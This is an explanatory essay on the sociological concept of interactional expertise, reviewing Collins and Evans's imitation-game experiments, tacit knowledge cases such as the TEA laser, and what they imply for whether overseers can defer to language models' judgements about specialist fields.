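# Can language-only models acquire interactional expertise, and when should overseers defer to them?

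## What interactional expertise is

Interactional expertise is the ability to talk about a specialist field as its practitioners do, and to judge its questions as they would, without being able to do their work. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans of Cardiff University introduced the term in print in 2002. Their main example was Collins himself, who had spent years among physicists searching for gravitational waves and could hold a technical conversation with them, though he had never built a detector or done a calculation for one. The idea can now be applied to large language models, which discuss nearly every science fluently but learned to do so mostly from text, without an apprenticeship in any of them. The questions here are whether such a system can acquire interactional expertise and when an overseer should defer to it. An overseer is the person or institution that decides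 whether to accept or act on the system's output. To defer is to accept a claim because of who or what made it, without judging the grounds oneself.

Suppose an official at a research council receives a paper arguing that the standard design for gravitational-wave detectors is mistaken. The official doesn't know this area of physics and asks a language model whether the paper deserves a full review. The model answers no, without hedging. The answer is fluent, but the official can't tell whether a gravitational-wave physicist would have given the same one.

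*Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) revisits an earlier study in which Collins sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper radically criticizing the orthodox detector, where light travels through evacuated tubes. Its author was a university physicist, and one recipient remarked that he clearly knew how to write a scientific paper. The recipients still ignored it. They had never heard of the author, who had little record of accomplishment, or of the journal, whose contributors mostly cited one another. The paper also resembled a tired genre of attacks on relativity. Hardly any of these reasons concern the paper's argument, so an outsider could have worked through every equation and missed them.

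### Talking and doing

Contributory expertise, which is what people ordinarily mean by expertise, is the ability to do the work of a field and add to it. Collins and Evans have changed their definition of interactional expertise over time. According to *The benefits of acquiring interactional expertise* (Plaisance, 2020), they first required only enough knowledge to "interact interestingly" with a field's members and carry out a sociological analysis. By 2007 they defined it as expertise in the language of a specialism without expertise in its practice, a considerably more demanding standard.

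An argument that Collins had in 2000 with Barry Barish, then director of LIGO, the American project to build detectors four kilometres long, illustrates interactional expertise. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) prints part of the transcript. Collins was defending a disaffected LIGO scientist's view that nobody yet understood the noise in such machines well enough to build them. Barish answered that a 40-metre prototype had already brought the noise down to the required level, and that the hundredfold increase in length would provide the remaining improvement needed. That sounds decisive to most readers, but Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, an arrangement that the large detectors would need. It had not, so Collins asked whether there could be noise that depended on the configuration. Barish said that of course there could, but that it would be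 "technical noise", which meant boring hard work and was no fundamental obstacle.

Many people can follow Barish's explanation once he has given it, but Collins and Evans reserve the term "interactional expertise" for the ability to find the next question to ask. Collins did not think this expertise entitled him to overrule Barish, who had to take responsibility for the decision. The ability to argue with experts is separate from having a say in what they do.

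Collins (2016), in *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, uses the division of labour to explain how someone can get this far without doing any physics. Each specialist in a large field masters one or two practical jobs and coordinates with everyone else through talk. An outsider who learns the talk is therefore only one job short of a novice. For the same reason, Collins now credits contributory experts with interactional expertise too, and calls people like himself "special" interactional experts. He finds the same skill in managers of big projects, peer reviewers and committees, all of whom settle technical questions mainly by talking.

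*Spot the physicist*, a review of their 2007 book in Physics World, did not accept this last step. The reviewer argued that a physicist from another field would referee a gravitational-wave paper better than a fluent sociologist, because experience of doing physics and handling data counts for more than a qualitative sense of what the specialists find important. This objection disputes the value of the fluency, not its existence, and it applies equally to a fluent machine.

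### The ladder, and why it cannot settle the matter

Collins and Evans place both kinds of expertise at the top of a scale. Plaisance describes the lower levels as requiring only reading.

| Rung | What a person has | How people usually get it |
|---|---|---|
| Beer-mat knowledge | Isolated facts, such as the rate at which falling objects accelerate | Picking them up anywhere |
| Popular understanding | A field's findings, often without the qualifications | Popular books and magazines |
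| Primary source knowledge | Familiarity with particular methods and results | The field's journal articles |
| Interactional expertise | Fluency in the field's language | Months or years in practitioners' company |
| Contributory expertise | Fluency plus the ability to do the work | Training and practice in the field |

The important break is between primary source knowledge and interactional expertise, according to Collins, because journals contain papers that look like all the others but that professionals ignore. Collins and Evans give the example of a 1996 paper by Joseph Weber, a pioneer of gravitational-wave research, which linked his claimed early sightings of gravitational waves to bursts of gamma rays. Anyone could read the paper, but only someone who knew the gravitational-wave community's talk would have known that the community ignored it. Insiders' ability to judge which colleagues,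 papers and claims deserve to be taken seriously is called domain-specific discrimination.

On this scheme, a model that learned from text has reached the third level of expertise and can go no higher. That would settle by definition whether models can acquire interactional expertise, and there are two reasons not to settle it that way.

Collins defined primary source knowledge with a human reader in mind, one who has a general education, perseveres with the journals, and brings to them only the tacit knowledge that everybody in the society shares. A language model reads far more than that person, including some of the informal writing in which scientists discuss one another's work. Collins and Thorne allow that the statistics of the written record might lead a model to "stumble on" criteria similar to the physicists' own. They doubt that physicists would be comfortable with this substitute,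 since a purely statistical measure of relevance would exclude radical new ideas along with crank ones. One of the physicists who dismissed the fringe paper volunteered that he knew the risk of missing "an unknown Einstein". The worry is reasonable, and researchers can test it by checking how models judge unusual papers.

The other reason is that the overseer, the official at the research council, wants to know whether the model's verdict agrees with that of competent insiders. The official cares how the model reached it only so far as that helps predict where the model will go wrong.

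### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

Reading supposedly misses tacit knowledge, which people use but have not put into words, or cannot. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins (2010) divides it into three kinds, which pose quite different problems for a system that learns from text.

*Relational* tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could spell out but haven't. They may be keeping it secret, or, as Collins writes in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, it may not occur to them that the other person needs telling. Collins and Thorne give the example of an early type of gas laser. Scientists who worked from the circuit diagram naturally stood a heavy capacitor on the bench, and their lasers did not work. Those who had spent time with a successful group copied its practice of mounting the capacitor upside down, just above the top electrode. This kept one electrical lead short and its inductance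 low, so the laser could work even if the builder did not know why.

*Somatic* tacit knowledge is held in the body, like the ability to balance on a bicycle. *Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and includes the sense of what other road users will do and expect that a cyclist needs in traffic, and the grasp of rules nobody has fully written down that a person needs to speak a language.

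Relational knowledge tends to reach print eventually. The laser builders came to describe their two traditions in terms of inductance, and a model trained on the later literature can learn this. But new unwritten knowledge keeps arriving at the research front. Somatic knowledge matters a great deal for riding, though it is much less clear that it matters for talking about riding. The serious dispute is over collective knowledge. Collins holds that relational and somatic knowledge can in principle be made explicit, while collective knowledge cannot "as far as we can foresee". Reyes-Galindo and Duarte (2015) argue in *Bringing tacit knowledge back to contributory and interactional expertise* that nobody acquires collective knowledge without immersion in the group that holds it.

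*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports that models can recover tacit knowledge from records of what experts did and write it out as concrete decision steps for novices. Collins could fairly reply that anything a model can write out this way was never collective knowledge in his sense. Even so, the result weakens the common argument that a system that learns from text cannot learn what experts have not said, because records of their decisions can sometimes reveal it.

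### Objections to the concept

Philosophers objected early on that the category was too broad. Selinger and Mix (2004) argued in *On interactional expertise* that it put activists, sociologists, critics, journalists and some science administrators on the same epistemic footing, and so risked losing the value a stricter version might have.

A decade later, Plaisance and Kennedy (2014) argued in *A Pluralistic Approach to Interactional Expertise* that the concept had become too narrow. They blamed the imitation game, a test in which a judge from a group questions a real member and a pretender and tries to tell them apart. Their example was the AIDS activists who learned the language of medical research by immersion and got the requirements for clinical trials changed. Those activists might well have failed an imitation game, because they openly criticized the medical establishment and had not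 learned to talk in a university. Plaisance and Kennedy would rather ask whether a person can speak the language well enough to have fruitful exchanges with contributory experts. They think outsiders are often valuable because they don't sound like everyone else.

Goddiksen, also writing in 2014, distinguished interactional expertise from the ability to pass an imitation game, according to a reply by Reyes-Galindo and Duarte. By their account, Goddiksen saw no principled reason why people could not acquire a basic level of this expertise from primary sources alone. They answered that immersion is an essential part of the definition, and that people who have only read the literature are much more likely to misjudge which papers are relevant and which are out of date.

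Collins and Evans deny that they ever required passing the game. They accept that interactional expertise comes in degrees, but they want a minimum standard. Claimants should be able to say what kinds of question would give them away in a game, how long they have spent with the specialists, and which publications in the field are credible. Without this minimum, they fear, an "interactional expertise lite" would qualify anyone with strong feelings about a technical issue, such as the parents who concluded from their own children's symptoms that the MMR vaccine causes autism. *Expertise revisited II*, the sequel to their paper, attributes the arguments of both Goddiksen and Plaisance and Kennedy partly to problems of definition.

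The term "interactional expertise" has been used for a level of fluency, a way of acquiring it, and the uses people put it to. If immersion is part of the definition, then no model that learned from text can have interactional expertise, and no experiment could show otherwise. If the term instead names an ability, immersion becomes a hypothesis about how that ability is acquired, and evidence could show whether models have it. The hypothesis has decent support for people but remains open for machines. Whether a person or model with this expertise should have a say in decisions is a separate question, as Collins saw in his argument with Barish.

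### What "language-only" means

The term "language-only model" is just as ambiguous. In the strict sense, it means a model trained only on written material, so all its knowledge of the world comes from text. People also use the term for systems that take in and put out only text but have had a further kind of training. Such a system attempts thousands of mathematical problems or computer programs, an automatic checker grades the attempts, and training strengthens whatever worked. It may also run code or search for documents. This is closer to practice than to reading, because the system learns from the results of its own attempts. Systems that take in images as well as text are still called "language models", though they are not language-only in any useful sense. Most of the leading models of 2026 take in images, and they have had the graded practice too.

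Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, denies that learning from the internet amounts to socialisation, the process by which people pick up a group's ways of speaking and judging by taking part in its life. But he describes the adjustments that developers make after the main training as a kind of retrospective socialisation. These adjustments give a model some human judgement that it did not get from internet text.

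This limits what a test can prove. Collins and Evans met the same difficulty with people when they proposed the strong interactional hypothesis, which holds that someone with maximal interactional expertise would be indistinguishable from a contributory expert in any test involving only language. Confirming it requires showing that those who passed had learned purely from language, and refuting it requires showing that those who failed had a full opportunity to learn. They remark that both conditions are rare and very easy to forget.

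The rule applies to machines with little change. When a leading model of 2026 passes for an expert, images, graded practice or human correction may have supplied what the text lacked, so its success does not show that text was enough. Only a strictly language-only model could show that directly. A model may fail because the relevant papers were absent from its training data, because it was too small, or because its developers trained it to be cautious, so its failure does not show that it needed a body or a place in the expert community.

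Collins and Thorne give a good example, though they draw a different conclusion from it. In 2023 ChatGPT failed a deliberately altered version of the Monty Hall problem, a well-known probability puzzle, but about a year later language models were getting it right. Collins and Thorne attribute the improvement to what people had written about the puzzle in the meantime, or to corrections developers had added by hand, and not to better reasoning. Whichever explanation is correct, the models had not joined a community of probability theorists between the failure and the success, so not belonging to one cannot be why they failed.

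## Experiments in which outsiders try to pass as experts

Experiments can test whether people become fluent in a field through talk alone, and Collins and Evans began running them in 2004. They adapted an old parlour game in which a man and a woman, both out of sight, answer written questions. The man pretends to be a woman, and a judge tries to work out which is which. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing replaced the pretender with a computer to create his famous test of machine intelligence. The Cardiff group's experiments used a human pretender, as the original game did.

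### How the game works

Evans, Collins and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Imitation Game as a method for comparative research*, set out three roles. The judge and the non-pretender both belong to the group in question, and the non-pretender answers truthfully from experience. The pretender is an outsider who tries to answer as a member would. The players communicate only in writing, so the judge can't go by voices or faces. A game then runs like this:

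1. The judge writes a question that a member should be able to answer and an outsider should not.
2. Both respondents answer, and the judge reads the two answers without knowing whose is whose.
3. The judge says which respondent is the pretender, rates that verdict on a confidence scale from 1 to 4, and gives a reason.
4. The judge asks more questions and finally gives a verdict on the whole exchange.

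Judges typically ask six to eight questions, according to *The Modified Imitation Game* (Arsal, Suss and colleagues, 2021). Researchers may also send the finished transcript to other judges, who give their own verdicts but cannot ask questions.

The identification ratio combines the verdicts into one number:

**Identification ratio = (right − wrong) ÷ (right + wrong + don't know)**

A verdict counts as right or wrong only if the judge's confidence was 3 or 4. Verdicts given with lower confidence count as "don't know", even if they are correct. Suppose twenty judges give one verdict each, and eleven are confident and right, three are confident and wrong, and six are unsure. The ratio is (11 − 3) ÷ 20, or 0.4. Evans and his co-authors also use a "pass rate", which is one minus the ratio, or 60 percent in this example.

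Only three of the twenty judges took the pretender for the real member with any confidence, so the pass rate of 60 percent is not the share of judges who made that mistake. The ratio would also be 0.4 if eight judges were right and the other twelve had no idea. A ratio of 0 can mean that the judges couldn't decide or that they split into two equal and confident camps. A negative ratio means that more judges were confidently wrong than confidently right.

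A ratio near 0 may show that the pretender was fluent, but careless judges or weak questions would also produce one. The Cardiff group therefore compares two conditions. In the "identify" condition, the pretenders have had little exposure to the talk of the judge's group, so the judges should catch them. In the "chance" condition, the pretenders have had a lot of exposure, so the judges should do no better than guessing. If the judges catch the pretenders who had little exposure, this shows that the procedure can detect ignorance, which makes their failure to catch the others stronger evidence of fluency.

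The control has a weakness. Researchers usually create the second condition by swapping the groups' roles, so that blind judges try to catch sighted pretenders in one condition and sighted judges try to catch blind pretenders in the other. If blind people asked better questions, the two ratios would differ even if both groups of pretenders were equally good.

### Who can pass as whom

Collins and Evans published the first of these experiments in 2006 with Rodrigo Ribeiro and Martin Hall. They studied colour blindness and perfect pitch, the ability to name a musical note on hearing it. Colour-blind people grow up among people who see colour and talk about it constantly, so they should pass as colour-seeing. People with normal colour vision seldom hear colour-blind people discuss their experience, so they should do worse at passing as colour-blind. People with perfect pitch are a minority living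 among people without it, and should find it easy to pretend that they lack it.

In 2007 the group ran an experiment with people who had been blind from a very early age. Lecture slides from the Cardiff School of Social Sciences give the identification ratios for all three experiments.

| Ability | Chance condition | Ratio | Identify condition | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour vision | Colour-blind people pose as colour-seeing | 0.05 | Colour-seeing people pose as colour-blind | 0.33 |
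| Perfect pitch | People with it pose as lacking it | 0.00 | People without it pose as having it | 0.73 |
| Sight | Blind people pose as sighted | 0.13 | Sighted people pose as blind | 0.86 |

Perfect pitch is the most useful case for explaining the asymmetry. The successful pretenders there were faking the absence of an ability, which suggests that blind people did not succeed simply because an ability is easier to fake than its absence. In both cases, the successful pretenders had spent their lives talking with the people they were imitating. Blind people talk with sighted people every day, while most sighted people rarely talk with blind people. Collins and Evans chose blindness as a hard case, hoping to find the point at which talk no longer made up for missing experience, and were "genuinely surprised" not to reach it.

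One of the transcripts on the slides concerns Hawk-Eye, a camera system that helps tennis umpires decide whether a ball was out. A blind person and a sighted person both answered as sighted people. One respondent said that in cricket the system was accurate to between two and four millimetres, and added that it did not really alter viewing. Two of the four judges thought this respondent was the blind one, and one of them could not believe that a sighted person would make the remark about viewing. The other two suspected the second respondent, one of them because the figure in millimetres seemed too specific to have reached the audio news services for blind people. This judge overlooked the possibility that a blind cricket fan talks to other cricket fans.

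These ratios are based on few verdicts. The counts on the blindness slide are consistent with only 14 in the identify condition and 56 in the chance condition. The gap between 0.13 and 0.86 is too wide to attribute to luck, but the 0.86 could easily have been much lower with different players. Arsal and colleagues point out that the analysis of the early experiments treated all verdicts as independent, even though some people played several roles and could carry what they had learned from one game into the next.

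Arsal and colleagues ran their own version with blind and sighted people and found a much weaker asymmetry. Eight blind and eight sighted people described how they would cross a street at traffic lights, once as themselves and once pretending to belong to the other group. Another 221 people judged the 32 descriptions one at a time. The researchers measured success with d′, which is 0 for guessing and rises as judges separate genuine descriptions from fakes more accurately. Blind judges scored 0.94 on sighted pretenders, which for an unbiased judge means being right about 68 percent of the time. Sighted judges scored 0.67 on blind pretenders, or about 63 percent right, though they should have scored about 0 if the earlier finding held. The uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap.

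This doesn't refute the Cardiff result, because Arsal and colleagues removed most of the game's conversation by setting a single question and allowing no follow-ups. Answer length may also have given some people away, since blind people describing their own crossings averaged 338 words and sighted people pretending to be blind averaged 184. Still, the study had far more judges than the original and allowed for repeated verdicts by the same person. It suggests that blind people's success at passing as sighted depends partly on the task.

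The immersion account also predicts that neither men nor women should be much worse at imitating the other, because they talk to each other all the time. In the Cardiff group's games on gender, the two ratios were 0.10 and 0.16, a difference that chance could easily produce. In *The imitation game*, Reisz (2017) recalls visiting Cardiff as a journalist, questioning a man and a woman who was pretending to be a man, and reaching a confident verdict that was "totally wrong".

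The European Research Council later paid for much larger games across several countries, in which 24 people played at once and each took every role in turn. Evans and colleagues used such games to study religion in seven European countries. They predicted that non-religious people would pass as Christians more easily in Italy and Poland, where religion is part of daily life, than in more secular countries such as Norway. They repeated the games about a year later and judged the data consistent with this prediction "despite some anomalous results".

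In South Africa, the researchers expected from American writing on race that black people would understand white culture better than white people understood black culture, but they found the opposite. Collins suggests that changing power relations might explain this, though he offered that explanation only after the result was known. In the *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the EU's portal for the research it funds, the project's researchers concede that the game is more complicated than it looks, produces noisy data and needs large samples.

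### Collins among the physicists

Collins himself was the pretender in the best-known game, played in 2005. The Cardiff physicist B. S. Sathyaprakash wrote seven technical questions about gravitational waves. Collins and a gravitational-wave physicist both answered them, and a go-between relayed all the emails to hide the addresses. The rules excluded mathematics. Nobody asked personal questions, such as who had supervised a respondent's doctorate, and the organizers edited out obvious marks of individual style.

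Sathyaprakash asked, for example, about a theory in which gravitational waves make a ring of particles swell and shrink while staying circular. Could a laser interferometer, the L-shaped kind of detector that LIGO uses, measure this? Ordinary gravitational waves typically lengthen one arm while shortening the other, and physicists look at the difference. One respondent answered yes, if physicists looked at the sum of the changes in the two arms instead. The other replied that it depended on where the source was, because from some directions both arms would change equally and give no signal. Neither answer contains an equation, but both would be hard to produce without a good understanding of how the instrument works.

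Nine other gravitational-wave physicists then read the exchange, knowing that one of the respondents was Collins. Seven said they could not tell which, and two chose Collins as the real physicist. The identification ratio is (0 − 2) ÷ 9, or −0.22.

Some popular accounts misreported this result. *An Enthusiastic Amateur is Worse Than Any Pro* (Orzel, 2006), a physicist's blog post, and OpenScience's *Scientific Expert or Not. Does it matter?* both said that seven of the nine judges had picked Collins. Both were commenting on a Slate article. The mistake makes the result sound more impressive but would change its meaning. If seven of nine judges choose the same wrong person, they have probably noticed a real difference between the two sets of answers and misread it, perhaps because one respondent writes more plainly and the judges take this for authority. Seven judges who can't decide are much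 better evidence that the answers were hard to tell apart.

Orzel was unimpressed in any case, because the questions were all qualitative. He argued that some of the best science writers have no science degree, so nobody should need a doctorate to answer half a dozen questions without mathematics. He thought just about anyone who had spent enough time reading about the projects and talking to people in the field could have done it. In a comment under the OpenScience post, "Harry", evidently Collins, replied that fully trained scientists from outside the field could not.

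The reviewer for Physics World would have exposed the sociologist by posing a mathematical problem. Collins and Evans defend the ban on mathematical questions by arguing that physicists don't do mathematics when they talk in meetings, referee papers or judge grant proposals. The reviewer put this to an experimental gravitational-wave physicist, who said that mathematics was central to the work. Both sides could be right, since mathematics can be central to physicists' work without taking up much of their conversation. But because of the ban, Collins's success is no evidence that he would notice a mistake in a derivation, as a referee sometimes must.

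### The second test and the gravity-gradient error

By 2015 Collins was attending only about one of the physicists' meetings a year and suspected that his expertise had faded. He arranged a more elaborate test, which *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins 2017) describes in detail. Sathyaprakash wrote eight new questions. This time the respondents were Collins, three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew Collins's work.

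Four other gravitational-wave physicists, and several groups who knew less, marked all 72 answers in random order. They gave each answer from 1 point ("does not know GW physics") to 4 ("knows GW physics"), so a respondent's total could range from 8 to 32. The table gives the average total for each group of respondents.

| Respondents | Marked by gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marked by physicists from other fields | Marked by other social scientists | Marked by Collins |
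|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 22 | 19 | 23 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 18 | 20 | 28 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 18 | 17 | 13 |
| Social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 18 | 19 | 11 |

The specialists gave Collins 25 points, close to the average of 27 for their own colleagues. The astronomers and astrophysicists got 19, barely ahead of the social scientists' 17. The most successful of the astronomers had learned about the field from seminars, from papers read as a member of review committees, and from articles at the level of Scientific American. These results are a fair answer to Orzel, because they suggest that even though the questions were qualitative, evidently not every scientist interested in the subject could answer them well.

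Markers who knew less were less able to tell the respondents apart. When gravitational-wave physicists did the marking, their colleagues and the social scientists scored ten points apart. The gap was seven points when the markers were social scientists familiar with Collins's work, and four when they were physicists from other fields. Markers who were other social scientists gave both groups 19 points and Collins slightly more.

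After the main exercise, Collins recruited only two physicists from other fields, one specializing in theoretical optics and the other in particle physics. One of them gave the specialists 25 and everybody else, including Collins, 18 or 19. The other's marks were close to random. Collins was puzzled that the only marker to separate him sharply from the specialists came from outside the field, and he wondered whether style had played a part.

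Collins's own marks showed what he had lost. He gave himself 28 and the specialists only 23, so he went back over the answers where he had marked them down. One was about the Einstein Telescope, a proposed underground detector. Sathyaprakash had asked which sources of noise would be reduced by putting it underground. An important one is the gravity gradient, the slight, changing pull of nearby moving matter on the detector's mirrors. Collins believed that the main source was air, whose density changes with the wind, and that a shallow tunnel would be enough to avoid it. The physicists had answered differently, and he concluded that they were wrong.

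Collins had been right ten years earlier. Since then physicists had found that the air had little effect and that the serious problem was tiny seismic ripples in the surface of the ground, which a detector can avoid only by going much deeper. Collins had missed the change, and he takes the episode as an example of how interactional expertise decays without constant contact with practitioners.

The episode also suggests that knowledge from any source, conversation or print, can go out of date when it stops being updated, as Collins's did. He quotes a 2011 review article that names seismic surface waves as the dominant source, so the newer view had been in print for about four years. Reading would have corrected him if he had known there was something to look up. Physicists he talked to regularly would probably have mentioned the change without being asked.

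Collins thought he could repair technical gaps like this one with a few emails or a short conversation. He was more troubled by the loss of domain-specific discrimination, his sense of whom to take seriously. When LIGO picked up its first gravitational wave in September 2015, he saved 104 of the physicists' emails from the first Monday and Tuesday. They came from 45 people, and he knew only about 20 of them even roughly. A few years earlier he would have known about 40. When he told one scientist that he had found an argument very weird, the scientist agreed but joked that it was perhaps less weird considering who had made it. Collins didn't know the person, so he could not judge what the joke implied. His score of 25 does not reflect this loss, because the eight questions were about detectors and signals, not people.

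### What a pass is worth

With only nine judges, the first test can't rule out that a sizeable minority of specialists would have caught Collins. If one gravitational-wave physicist in four could have confidently picked him out, a panel of nine would still include no such physicist about 7.5 percent of the time. For the second test, Collins gives only an average for the three specialists, so it is hard to tell whether his 25 points fell within their normal range or below it.

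Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, had people impersonate someone they knew in front of a judge who knew them both. The judges were right in 17 of 30 games, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 39 to 73 percent. Even 30 games are too few to tell whether the judges were guessing or had an ability that would make them right nearly three times in four. An experimenter who reported only "no significant difference from chance" would be correct but would not have shown that the impersonators were as convincing as the people they impersonated. To show that, the experimenter has to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, and then collect enough verdicts to rule out a difference that large.

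Adding more judges would not help if they could not tell experts from outsiders. In the second test, the social scientists without a connection to Collins's work would have passed everyone, including people whom the specialists rated only just above "unconvincing". A claim that somebody has passed an imitation game therefore means little unless we know who the judges were and whether they caught anyone else.

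Sathyaprakash wrote the questions for both physics tests, so neither covered topics that did not occur to him. The nine judges in the first test worked from a finished exchange, so they could not press a respondent on a weak answer the way Collins had pressed Barish. The markers in the second test could not do so either. Neither test therefore measured the ability to come up with the next question. Collins and Evans acknowledge several of these limits. They add that most of their other results compare groups and so are weak evidence of what any individual can do.

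The games also don't show whether the successful pretenders learned from conversation or from reading. Collins had talked with gravitational-wave physicists for decades, but he had also read their papers and email and written several books about them. The astronomers had done less of all of these. Their low scores show that occasional seminars and some reading were not enough, but don't show that no amount of reading would be enough. To separate the effects of reading and conversation, an experimenter would have to compare people who had only read about a field with people who had only talked about it, after equal time and effort, and none of these games did so.

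## The view that expertise requires membership of the expert community

Collins has a theory of why talk should matter more than reading, which he and the computer scientist Simon Thorne have applied to language models. If they are right, a model trained on everything a field has published could still be an outsider to that field.

Collins's theory starts from the claim that knowledge belongs to groups, and that an individual brain mostly extracts it from the groups around it. He compares a person to a thermometer, whose reading depends on the liquid it is in. A child raised in a different society would learn a different language and a different sense of what is dirty, even though the child's brain would be much the same.

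### Groups within groups

Collins pictures society as a fractal, a shape whose parts resemble the whole, like a cauliflower whose florets consist of smaller florets. The top level holds what nearly everyone in a society shares, such as the native language and the moral code. Scientists are one of many groups below it, physicists are a group within science, and gravitational-wave physicists are a group within physics. At every level, people become members by spending time with existing members. A set of people counts as a group in this sense only if they share tacit knowledge. Shoelace wearers share none, so anyone could pass as one by telling a simple lie.

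The order in which a person joins these groups also matters. Small children learn to speak at home, and Collins speculates that they also get their first idea of truth there, because their parents always call the same object by the same name. School adds written language, and a university or an apprenticeship adds the language of a specialism. A language model starts partway through the school stage and then takes in the writing of every group at once, including groups that a parent or a physicist would have kept out.

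Exclusion is essential to the theory. Collins writes that "a better socialisation is a narrowly restricted socialisation", contrary to the common belief that more data makes a better model. A small group of scientists working on something new need to share assumptions and trust one another's reports, so they are careful about admitting strangers. Nobody screens the internet in this way. For example, Google Scholar credits Collins with 503 publications, about twice as many as he thinks he has written, and he doesn't recognize most of the extra ones.

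Collins uses a thought experiment to answer the objection that models go wrong because they aren't conscious. He imagines a newborn who can miraculously read and has the whole internet but no family. He thinks this child, though conscious, would form no stable picture of the world. Nobody can check this, but the thought experiment makes clear that his argument doesn't depend on any special property of brains. If somebody brought up a machine properly, it could in principle become a member of the community.

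Collins does think that neural networks, the kind of system that underlies language models, come nearer to socialisation than any earlier generation of AI. Older AI programs followed rules that programmers had obtained from human experts, and the rules went out of date. Neural networks find patterns in what people write, so they can keep up as the writing changes. Collins's work on interactional expertise also leads him towards this view, because if a machine can learn most of what practice teaches through language, it has much less need of a robot body.

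Collins also admits that he would have no hope of passing an imitation game on the AI content of his own paper. An anonymous referee thought the paper was already outdated, partly because a newer version of ChatGPT no longer credited Collins with books that don't exist. Collins replied that critics are useful when they say what machines will never be able to do without some missing ingredient, because everyone learns something if the critics turn out to be wrong.

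### What the laser builders could not read

The theory matters to an overseer largely because not everything worth knowing is soon published. Collins's best-known evidence for this is the gas laser with the upside-down capacitor.

In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) traced how the design of the TEA laser spread from the Canadian defence laboratory that invented it. The laboratory had one running in 1968 but kept it secret until 1970. In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. Someone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days. Several people had tried to build one using only written sources, including preprints and internal reports, but Collins met nobody who had succeeded that way. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a group with a working laser, or had taken on someone from such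 a group.

A correct circuit diagram can leave out details that a builder needs. The diagram for this laser showed a wire from the capacitor to the top electrode, but not how long the wire could be. In many circuits the length hardly matters, but this laser needed a high-voltage pulse so short that no arc had time to form in the gas. A longer wire has more inductance, which resists sudden changes in current. In Collins and Thorne's account, builders who stood the capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long, had followed the diagram exactly and still failed.

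Written instructions could also be too strict. One laboratory passed on a set of equations for the curved shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that builders had to follow them very precisely. A second laboratory found the machining impossible. A third filed the shapes roughly from templates, and an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both were completely successful. Collins estimated that the British builders could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to one another.

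Some of this was secretiveness. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article was "never enough to enable anyone else to do it", and that this was how authors kept rivals from knowing as much as they did. But authors could choose to publish what they hold back. A better argument for Collins's view is that the successful laboratories didn't understand their own lasers. One builder had four contradictory theories of how the device worked. An article can't include an explanation that nobody has, but a visitor to the laboratory can copy the arrangement without knowing why it works.

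A detailed enough article might allow copying too. By the time Collins wrote, one journal had printed scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers, and an American laboratory was trying to build from them. The laboratory began by phoning the authors to ask whether the tolerances were really correct.

Such gaps can last a long time. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, describes Russian measurements of how long a small sapphire cylinder keeps vibrating after being set ringing. Western laboratories failed to match them for about twenty years, until the summer of 1999. Part of the skill was supporting the crystal without absorbing its energy, and Collins attributes the delay partly to missing tacit knowledge.

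Both cases concern making apparatus work, which is contributory expertise, but they also bear on talk. A language model trained in 1971 on everything in print would have explained the TEA laser fluently but left out the length of the wire, and its user could not have noticed the omission. Since such details tend to reach print eventually, the risk to an overseer is greatest in fields where the important discoveries are recent.

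### The paper that physicists declined to read

Overseers more often need to judge which claims to take seriously than to know how to mount a capacitor. In *Rejecting Knowledge Claims*, Collins studied how specialists make this judgement by emailing a dozen of them the fringe paper on gravitational-wave detectors. The paper argued that the detectors, the product of a billion-dollar international effort, could not work because their light travelled through a vacuum. Ten specialists replied, five of them very senior.

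None of the ten had heard of the paper, only one had heard of its author, and two had heard of the journal. None intended to study it further. Only one said he could dismiss it immediately on purely technical grounds, because calculations he had done years earlier disagreed with it.

Collins and Thorne list eight reasons for ignoring the paper. Collins supplied the first, and the physicists reported the other seven. Collins and Thorne regard nearly all of them as tacit judgements that people acquire in small groups, mostly through speech. The table pairs each reason with what a model might learn from text. The right-hand column is an inference, since nobody seems to have tested models on each reason separately.

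| Reason for ignoring the paper | Could a model recover it from text? |
|---|---|
| Training had directed the physicists' attention elsewhere | Partly, from what the field cites and discusses |
| Tacit aspects of the style were wrong | Probably, since style is a property of text |
| They had never heard of the journal | Indirectly, if the field's main literature rarely cites it |
| They had never heard of the author | Indirectly, in the same way |
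| They had never come across this or similar work by the author | Only if the model can distinguish obscure work from work missing from its training data |
| The author had little record of accomplishment | Largely, since publication records are public |
| The journal and paper drew on a small circle of authors who cited one another | Yes, though no rule fixes how much is too much |
| Attacks on relativity were past their "sell-by date" | Yes for an old dispute, but perhaps not for one that insiders dropped last month |

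The physicists themselves did some of this by reading. One skimmed the journal's website and found the same few authors in most issues. Others looked up the author's record online. Collins could answer that only physicists in the field knew the standards for judging these public facts. He had never heard of the author either, but he couldn't infer anything from that because he didn't know whom he ought to have heard of. A very experienced physicist from another field searched for the author and saw "no obvious red flags".

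This answer is convincing for human outsiders, who read a few papers at most. But a model that has taken in most of a field's literature has some basis for estimating whom a specialist would know. It also may not need all eight reasons. Collins could use only the last one, and he still correctly guessed how the physicists would react.

Joseph Weber's 1996 paper is a harder case because it lacks most of the warning signs. Weber had founded the field of gravitational-wave detection, and the paper looked respectable, even exciting. But by about 1975 most specialists had stopped believing his claims to have detected gravitational waves. When Collins asked around in the late 1990s, he found no one in the field who had read the paper, though its result would have merited a Nobel Prize if correct.

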